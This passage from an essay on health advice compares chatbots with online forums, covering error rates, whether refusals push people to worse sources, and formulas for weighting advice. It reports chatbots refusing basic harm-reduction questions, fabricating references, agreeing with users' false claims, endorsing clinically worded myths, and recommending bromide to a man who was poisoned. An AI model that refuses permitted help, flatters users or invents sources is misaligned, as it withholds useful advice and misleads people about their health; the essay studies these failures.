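The result changes if forum readers can spot some of the bad advice. If they follow only 5% of the forum's wrong answers, perhaps because other users have objected, the forum misleads 10 people and the chatbot 15. The three-format experiment gives little reason to expect forum readers to be this discerning, since they were, if anything, slightly worse than chatbot readers at telling true claims from false ones. But they saw a post rather than a real argument between users.

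The availability argument also depends on how many chatbot users would otherwise have read a forum. If all 1,000 would have, the chatbot reduces the number misled from 30 to 15. If only 500 would have, and the rest would have asked nobody, the forum would also have misled 15, so the chatbot doesn't change the total. If fewer than 500 would have read a forum, the chatbot increases the total. But some of those who asked nobody might have taken the drug anyway, and would have missed any correct warning.

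Counting people also treats all mistakes as equally serious. A chatbot that is rarely wrong could still be more dangerous than a forum if its few mistakes include telling people they don't need an ambulance. The argument that chatbots add no risk therefore doesn't hold in general, and neither does the argument that they must add risk because people trust them.

### Whether refusals push people to worse sources

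Nelson's parents want the court to make ChatGPT refuse all questions about illicit drugs. A common objection is that people whose questions are refused will go to a forum and get worse advice. Using the invented figures, if the chatbot refused all 1,000 people and they all went to a forum, the number misled would double from 15 to 30. If only half went and the others gave up, the number misled would stay at 15, but only 60 people would follow a right answer, compared with 285 if the chatbot had replied. A refusal can do harm by withholding good advice even if it doesn't increase the number of people misled.

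No study appears to have measured where people go after a chatbot refuses a drug question, but there is reason to doubt that most would turn to a forum. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people who used chatbots for advice on health and relationships, found that many had hesitated to ask online communities because their questions were so sensitive. People who chose a chatbot for similar reasons might not post a drug question on Reddit after a refusal, although they could still read old threads.

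People whose question is refused could also try another chatbot. In the test by Choo and colleagues, Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 refused to answer a basic harm reduction question that Gemini and ChatGPT both answered. Someone who switched from Llama 4 or DeepSeek R1 to Gemini would have ended up with a better source. Others may keep asking, as Nelson did. Filter reports that ChatGPT refused his first question about drugs in 2023 and that he kept returning to it.

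Drugbot, a chatbot developed by the British charity Cranstoun and the digital health company Substancy, gives harm reduction information but won't discuss buying or making drugs, and doesn't give its own advice on medical detox. If a message suggests an overdose risk or a wound, it is designed to direct the person to human help. A moderator of Reddit's r/Drugs community pinned a link to Drugbot there, and Drugbot's developers say they have used community feedback to improve it. It would be useful to know whether forum users give its answers more weight because a moderator they know has recommended it.

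## How much weight each source deserves

Researchers have measured error rates from zero to about half for chatbots' health answers, and the rates for health forums vary almost as widely. Much of the variation comes from which questions the researchers asked and what they counted as an error. We can't tell from these figures which source is more accurate in general, but they show where each tends to fail. A reader who has some idea of how reliable a source is can use simple formulas to calculate how much weight it deserves.

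### Error rates for chatbots

Chatbots had one of their worst results of 2026 in a *BMJ Open* study by Nicholas Tiller and colleagues, who put 50 questions to each of five chatbots. About half of the 250 answers were somewhat or highly problematic, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic*. One question, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?*, was how much raw milk to drink for its health benefits. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that the chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition.

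That rate is probably too high for ordinary use. The researchers wrote questions to push the chatbots toward misleading answers, and they tested free versions from February 2025 (The New Daily, 2026). But people who have heard that raw milk is healthy do ask leading questions, so the test isn't entirely artificial.

For more ordinary questions, results depend a good deal on the model. In *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (2025), nine physicians judged answers to everyday health questions, and ChatGPT-4o was accurate 84.6% of the time, versus 50.0% for a small model, Llama3-8b. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians rated 888 answers from four chatbots to 222 patient questions. The share of problematic answers ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama, and the share of unsafe ones from 5% to 13%, according to *Comparative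 Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*. So most of the problematic answers were not unsafe.

Some newer models have done better. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* reports four chatbots' answers to 11 questions about a wrist injury. ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity made no errors, while Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash each gave four answers containing something inaccurate or misleading. None of the 44 answers was potentially harmful. But the test was so short that a chatbot that got a fifth of such questions wrong would still have about a 9% chance of a perfect score.

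The figures are worse for harder cases. In *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them*, Klaus and MacCarthy (2026) describe NOHARM, a benchmark of 100 clinical cases that relies on the judgement of 29 physicians. Advice from the best model they list, GPT-5.5, had the potential to cause severe harm 8.9% of the time, compared with 24.5% for the worst, Llama 4 Maverick. Klaus and MacCarthy go too far in applying these rates to health answers in general, because a simple question, such as how long a cough lasts, is less likely to lead to severely harmful advice.

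All these tests gave the chatbot a clear question. Real users have to work out what to mention, and this can matter more than the model's knowledge. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, had 1,298 people in the UK work through medical scenarios. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to models including GPT-4o, the models identified the condition 95% of the time and the right course of action 56% of the time, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. When participants described the scenarios to the chatbots, the figures fell to less than 35% and about 44%. Bean and colleagues conclude that people are better off searching online or using their own judgement.

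A chatbot might recover some of this loss by asking more questions. In *TeleMedBench* (2026), a test of simulated online consultations, models that asked more questions and wrote longer replies tended to make better clinical decisions, but they also made more factual errors, including some potentially harmful ones.

### Error rates for forums

Most studies of forum accuracy predate ChatGPT, so at least people wrote the posts. Farrell (2018) checked replies on two parenting forums against medical reference works (*Accuracy of online discussion forums on common childhood ailments*). Knoepke, Slack and colleagues (2018) assessed two years of advice on an anonymous board for people with implanted defibrillators, which shock the heart back into rhythm (*Quality of Medical Advice Provided Between Members of a Web-Based Message Board*). *Assessment of information quality in the largest Danish Facebook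 group* covers a group for people with asthma, allergies and eczema, where members may be less anonymous.

| Community | What the researchers judged | Sound or useful | Wrong or misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyCenter | 74 replies with advice | 54% | 16% |
| WhattoExpect | 337 replies with advice | 47% | 6% |
| Defibrillator board | 82 pieces of advice | 50% | 24% |
| Danish Facebook group | 7,515 comments | 11% | 12% |

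Much of the remaining advice on the parenting forums was about natural remedies, and Farrell found no good evidence for or against them. When a reply was wrong, other people had usually given sound advice on the same topic, so a parent who read several threads would probably have seen it. Farrell is a librarian and judged all the replies alone.

Members of the defibrillator board usually gave sound general advice, but their specific advice was often poor. They explained well how the devices work, but some told others to start taking particular vitamins. They also tended to understate the risks of surgery and overstate those of electric razors and tattoo needles. People who go to a forum because a general website didn't cover their case are therefore looking for the less reliable kind of advice.

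Comments in the Danish group that encouraged people to change their behavior were also often inaccurate. Of 1,698 such comments, 52% (about 880) were inaccurate, which is nearly as many as all the misleading comments.

Some forums give better advice. *Information Sharing in Neurosurgery Topics Among Pediatric Patients and Loved Ones*, a study of Reddit posts, found no obvious misinformation, and the people replying generally acknowledged the limits of their knowledge. Cole, Watkins and Kleine (2016), in *Health Advice from Internet Discussion Forums*, asked doctors and members of the public to score 25 threads from Reddit, Mumsnet and a site called Patient. Of the 78 complete assessments, 63 put the thread in the better half of the scale and three in the worst band.

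Even doctors disagreed about how good a thread was. One thread was about whether five months is too young to expose a baby to chickenpox. On a scale from 5 (best) to 25 (worst), one doctor gave it 10 and another gave it 23.

### Why these rates can't be compared

The 6% on WhattoExpect and the 21.6% for Claude count different things, so they don't show that parents are more accurate than chatbots. A chatbot's answer may contain a dozen claims, and one bad claim can make the whole answer problematic, while a forum reply may be a single sentence. The chatbot also had to answer every question, while parents could skip questions they had nothing to say about.

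The misinformation rate also depends on which comments are counted. In the Danish group, 12% of all comments were misleading, but 77% neither informed nor misinformed anyone. Of the rest, about half were misleading. *The "Loci" of Misinformation and Its Correction* reports a similar pattern in mental health communities, where 26.2% of members' statements contained misinformation. The rate was 9.2% for emotional support and 56.6% for statements of fact.

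A fair comparison would put the same questions to both sources and have the same people judge the answers without knowing where they came from. Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026) came close to this design in *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*. Four medical practitioners rated answers by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 50 recent questions from r/AskDocs, alongside the most upvoted physician reply to each. Moderators had checked those physicians' credentials, so the study can't show how an ordinary anonymous post would fare. Across all the study's tasks, which also included images and medical letters, pairs of clinicians agreed 59% to 80% of the time on whether an output met a criterion, so a different panel could easily produce a different error rate.

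Izadi, Mosavari and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, compared chatbots with clinicians on 40 patient questions about weight-loss surgery. On a scale from −1 to 3, seven chatbots from 2023 averaged 2.55 and 15 clinicians averaged 1.92. The clinicians had to answer aloud, and the researchers scored "I don't know" as completely wrong and potentially harmful. That scoring is strange, because "I don't know" is one of the most useful things an adviser can tell a patient, and it favors sources that always have an answer.

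### The best weight for a number

A formula gives the weight that numerical advice deserves. The error sizes in the examples below are invented.

Suppose the woman with the cough combines her own estimate of how long coughs last with an adviser's:

final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × advice

Here w is the weight on advice. Suppose also that both estimates are unbiased, meaning that neither tends to be too high or too low, and that their errors are independent, so that knowing how far off she is reveals nothing about the adviser. The variance of an error is the square of its standard deviation, which is roughly its typical size. The variance of the error in her final estimate is then:

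(1 − w)² × own error variance + w² × adviser's error variance

This is smallest where its slope with respect to w is zero:

w = own error variance / (own error variance + adviser's error variance)

If her errors have a standard deviation of 4 days and the chatbot's have a standard deviation of 2 days, the best weight for the chatbot's estimate is 16/(16 + 4), or 0.8. If her guess is 10 days and the chatbot's is 20, she should settle on 18. If the adviser is no better than she is, with a standard deviation of 4 days, the best weight is 16/(16 + 16), or 0.5, and she should settle on 15.

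Advice can still help a lot when its weight is somewhat wrong. Her typical error is 4 days without advice and 1.8 days if she gives the better adviser a weight of 0.8. It is 2.5 days if she is too cautious and uses 0.4, and 2 days if she simply adopts the chatbot's figure. Following an adviser completely is close to ideal when the adviser is much better than the reader.

Studies usually find that people move 30 to 35% of the way toward advice. Under the formula, that is the right amount if the adviser's typical error is about 1.4 to 1.5 times as large as the person's own. Someone who knows the subject well could reasonably assume this about a random stranger, but someone who doesn't would be underrating a good chatbot by assuming the same about it.

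If an adviser tends to be off in one direction and the reader is unbiased, the adviser deserves less weight, because the square of the bias has to be added to the adviser's error variance. For a reader with a standard deviation of 4 days, a source with a standard deviation of 2 days that tends to run 4 days too high deserves a weight of 16/(16 + 4 + 16), or about 0.44. A forum writer who sells cough syrup might be very consistent and still deserve less weight than an inconsistent stranger with nothing to sell.

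### Five forum replies instead of one

A forum's main advantage is that several people can answer. Averaging their estimates cancels out some of their errors, but only to the extent that they make different ones. If n writers all have the same error variance and the correlation between any two writers' errors is r, the variance of their average is:

one writer's error variance × (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

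Suppose five people reply. The error in each reply has a standard deviation of 4 days, the same as the reader's, and is independent of the reader's error.

| Correlation between writers' errors | Typical error of the average | Best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 days | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 2.4 days | 0.74 |
| 0.8 | 3.7 days | 0.54 |

Five mediocre forum writers whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 together deserve nearly as much weight as a chatbot twice as accurate as any of them. Even a thousand such writers would deserve only about 0.56 of the total weight. If the correlation is 0.8, five writers deserve hardly more weight than one.

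Forum posters could easily make the same mistake, because they read the earlier replies before writing their own, and many have heard the same folk remedy or read the same website. Their agreement is therefore the strongest evidence when they seem to have reached their answers separately, for example because they report their own experiences and don't just endorse the first reply.

A simple average also works badly when one answer is far from the rest. In the thread with replies of 15, 20 and 55 days, the average is 30, which nobody suggested. The middle answer, 20, is probably a better guide.

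### The best weight for a yes-or-no claim

Bayes' rule gives the probability a reader should assign to a true-or-false claim after a source affirms it. The numbers here are also invented.

Suppose a source affirms 90% of the true claims people ask about and 30% of the false ones. A reader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false. After the source affirms it, the probability that it is true is:

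(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

The reader's confidence in the claim should rise from 50% to 75%. Someone who started at 10% because the claim sounded odd should rise only to 25% and still think it probably false. A surprising claim needs a better source than a plausible one, so it isn't unreasonable for people to find counterintuitive advice less credible.

By the same calculation, agreement from a source that tends to go along with the user deserves little weight. If a chatbot affirms 90% of true claims but 80% of false ones, its agreement should raise the reader's confidence in a claim only from 50% to about 53%. The weight a source deserves depends on how much more often it affirms true claims than false ones, so one that always agrees deserves none, even if most of the claims it affirms are true.

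### Mistakes that chatbots and forums share

Someone who finds a chatbot's answer repeated on a forum may feel twice as sure of it. In the last example, if both sources affirm 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones and make their mistakes independently, two affirmations should raise the reader's confidence from 50% to 90%. If the chatbot is only repeating what it learned from the forum, the second answer adds nothing, and the reader should stay at the 75% justified by the first.

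Chatbot advice and forum posts are not fully independent. Chatbots are trained on Reddit threads and wellness blogs as well as scientific papers, as The New Daily notes. Some also search the web while answering, so they may cite the same thread the reader would have found. Nobody seems to know how strongly chatbot and forum errors are correlated, and the correlation probably varies by topic. It should be highest for rare conditions and new drugs, where forum posts make up a larger share of the available writing.

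A forum claim can also become more persuasive when a chatbot restates it. On the forum, bad spelling, a sales link or an angry reply may give readers some reason to doubt the claim, but the chatbot's version may have none of these. *Generative AI and health misinformation* describes evidence that language models often add scientific-sounding reasons to false claims, which makes the claims seem more plausible.

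Omar and colleagues tested how language models themselves respond to false claims in different settings, in a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. They gave 20 models a total of 3.4 million prompts containing false medical information, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center. Some prompts were real hospital discharge notes to which the researchers had added one false recommendation, and others were health myths from Reddit, according to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* The researchers also used 300 short clinical scenarios.

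Particle.news' *Lancet Study Finds Popular Chatbots Endorse Harmful Medical Myths When Phrased Clinically* reports that the models failed to challenge false claims about 9% of the time when the wording was casual and about 46% when it was clinical. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) quotes Eyal Klang, one of the study's leaders, as saying that AI systems can treat "confident medical language as true by default".

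Style may not explain the whole difference. Common Reddit myths have often been debunked elsewhere, so the models may have learned the corrections, but nobody had debunked the recommendations that the researchers made up. The study also put the false claims in the prompt, so it doesn't measure how often forum mistakes get into answers through training. It is partly reassuring that the models challenged roughly nine in ten casually worded false claims. Someone who is unsure about a forum post could learn something by asking a chatbot about it, particularly if they paste in the original wording.

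Chatbots seem more likely to repeat misinformation when it looks scholarly. In 2024, researchers invented an eye condition called "bixonimania" and put fake papers about it online, one of which stated that the whole paper was made up. Within weeks, chatbots were mentioning the condition to users who described their symptoms, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. A forum would soon have become a poor check on those answers if its members had been asking chatbots about their red eyes and repeating what they were told.

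Chatbots can also pass on information from people with something to sell. Researchers at Simon Fraser University asked six chatbots common questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, for which some private clinics offer stem cell treatment. The chatbots directed users to potentially misleading information from private providers, according to the university's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026).

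One case shows how much harm a chatbot's answer can do when nobody else checks it. Illingworth (2026), in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet and read in ChatGPT that bromide could replace it. He ate sodium bromide instead of table salt for three months and arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. His bromide level was more than 200 times the upper limit of the normal range. It would be hard to trace the suggestion to any one text that ChatGPT had learned from. Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots in 2026 and none made the same mistake, but he found that their answers to health questions left things out.

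### Whether hedges, labels and links help

A reader who knows only a source's average reliability has to give all its answers the same weight. Designers could help by marking the answers that deserve less weight. Suppose again that a chatbot affirms 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but now hedges some of its answers. It affirms 80% of true claims and 10% of false ones firmly, and another 10% of true claims and 20% of false ones with a hedge. A reader who thought a claim was 50% likely to be true should raise that to 89% after a firm answer and lower it to 33% after a hedged one. If the hedges were random, they would carry no information, and the reader should move to 75% after either kind of answer.

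In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, even random hedges helped, probably by prompting people to check. The AI was wrong on half of the yes-or-no questions, so readers can use the published rates of agreement and accuracy to work out how often people agreed with its right answers and with its wrong ones.

| | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
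| No hedges | 95% | 67% | 28 points |
| Half hedged, first person | 98% | 52% | 46 points |
| Half hedged, impersonal | 96% | 60% | 36 points |
| No AI | 83% | 34% | 48 points |

(For people without the AI, agreement means giving the answer that the AI would have given.)

When the AI hedged in the first person, people were more likely to reject its wrong answers but no more likely to reject its right ones. Even so, they did only about as well as they would have with a search engine and no AI. An AI that gets half of all yes-or-no questions wrong deserves no weight, yet people who saw no hedges accepted two thirds of its wrong answers.

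Other designs have done less well. In experiments by Warren and colleagues and by Li and Aral, high-confidence indicators and references raised trust whether or not they were justified. Matching an explanation's wording to the model's own probability, as Steyvers and colleagues did in their reanalysis, seems worth testing on health answers.

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) documents that general disclaimers have become less common in AI answers about medicine. This may matter less than it sounds, because a notice that appears on every answer can make people more cautious overall but can't help them tell which answers to doubt. It would be more useful to remind people to see a doctor when an answer depends on information the chatbot doesn't have.

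Links could help people tell good advice from bad, but only if people opened them and the sources existed. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports that 18.2% to 50.0% of ChatGPT-5.2's references were made up, as were 10.0% to 58.3% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, which looks less impressive but doesn't mislead anyone. A developer could have software check that each reference exists before showing it, but checking that it supports the claim is harder and more important.

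### Whether people defer too little or too much

Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, encourages patients to use AI because medical care is expensive and hard to get. In OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), he argues that its advice is "substantially better than nothing" and better than a second cousin's. There is a good case for many people giving chatbots more weight than they do. A typical reader knows little medicine, so an adviser doesn't have to be very accurate to deserve a weight well above the usual 30 to 35%. Chatbots from 2023 did better than a group of clinicians on common questions about weight-loss surgery, even if the scoring favored them. A person who discounts a chatbot's answer in favor of a forum post may be choosing a source that makes even more mistakes.

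The argument that people defer too much to chatbots rests on what happens when the chatbots are wrong. In the study by Shekar and colleagues, participants trusted the AI's low-accuracy answers nearly as much as its high-accuracy ones. Chatbots also seldom respond that they don't know, and in Tiller's study they refused only two of the 250 questions. In a West Health-Gallup survey cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer, 14% of those who used AI for health said that something AI told them had led them to skip a provider visit they would otherwise have made. Some of those visits may have been unnecessary, so the figure doesn't measure harm, but it shows that people act on the answers without anyone checking them.

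These arguments conflict less than they seem to. Wachter compares chatbots with no advice or a relative's, while Bean and colleagues compared them with online searches and people's own judgement. People may also give chatbots too little weight on average and far too much when the chatbots are wrong. In that case, telling everyone to trust chatbots more would lead people to follow more good answers and more bad ones, and telling everyone to trust them less would lead people to follow fewer of both. Which is better would depend on how serious the mistakes are. More deference is probably worth the risk when someone asks what a cholesterol result means, but it isn't when they ask whether chest pain can wait until Monday.

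### Which questions suit which source

Chatbots are the better first choice for general questions that a textbook could answer, such as what a test measures or how a drug works. They seem to do better when the question is narrow. In Tiller's study, open-ended questions produced 40 highly problematic answers and only 51 that were fine, while closed questions produced better answers. Details about the patient also help. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a study in *JAMA Network Open* in which 21 models got the diagnosis wrong 80% of the time when they had limited information about a patient, but performed well once they had more. When asking about a symptom, it therefore helps to mention age, other conditions and medicines without waiting for the chatbot to ask.

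Adam Rodman, a hospital doctor who studies AI at Harvard Medical School, advises people not to use chatbots to decide whether something is an emergency. He told OPB that a good time to use one is just before or after seeing a doctor. The doctor can then correct the chatbot's mistakes, which removes most of the danger of giving it too much weight.

Forums are better for questions about people's experiences, such as how soon they felt able to drive after an operation or how they coped with a side effect. They are a poor place to find out whether to start or stop a medicine. If a post recommends a medicine, the reader should look for objections further down the thread and ask a pharmacist, whose advice is probably independent of the forum.

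The most useful way to check a chatbot's answer or a forum post is against a source that doesn't depend on it. Asking the same chatbot whether it is sure adds little, and so does reading more replies from people who all learned of a remedy from the same video. Opening a cited page is better if the reader also checks who runs it, since a clinic that sells stem cell treatments is not an independent source on whether they work.

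Chatbot designers could show when an answer relies mainly on forum posts and keep the original wording visible so that readers can judge it. Forum operators could label replies copied from a chatbot, though they would have to rely on members to disclose the copying. Either change would help readers work out whether two sources that agree are independent. Developers should test both changes before adopting them, and measure whether people accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones, because average trust can rise or fall without people getting better at telling them apart.
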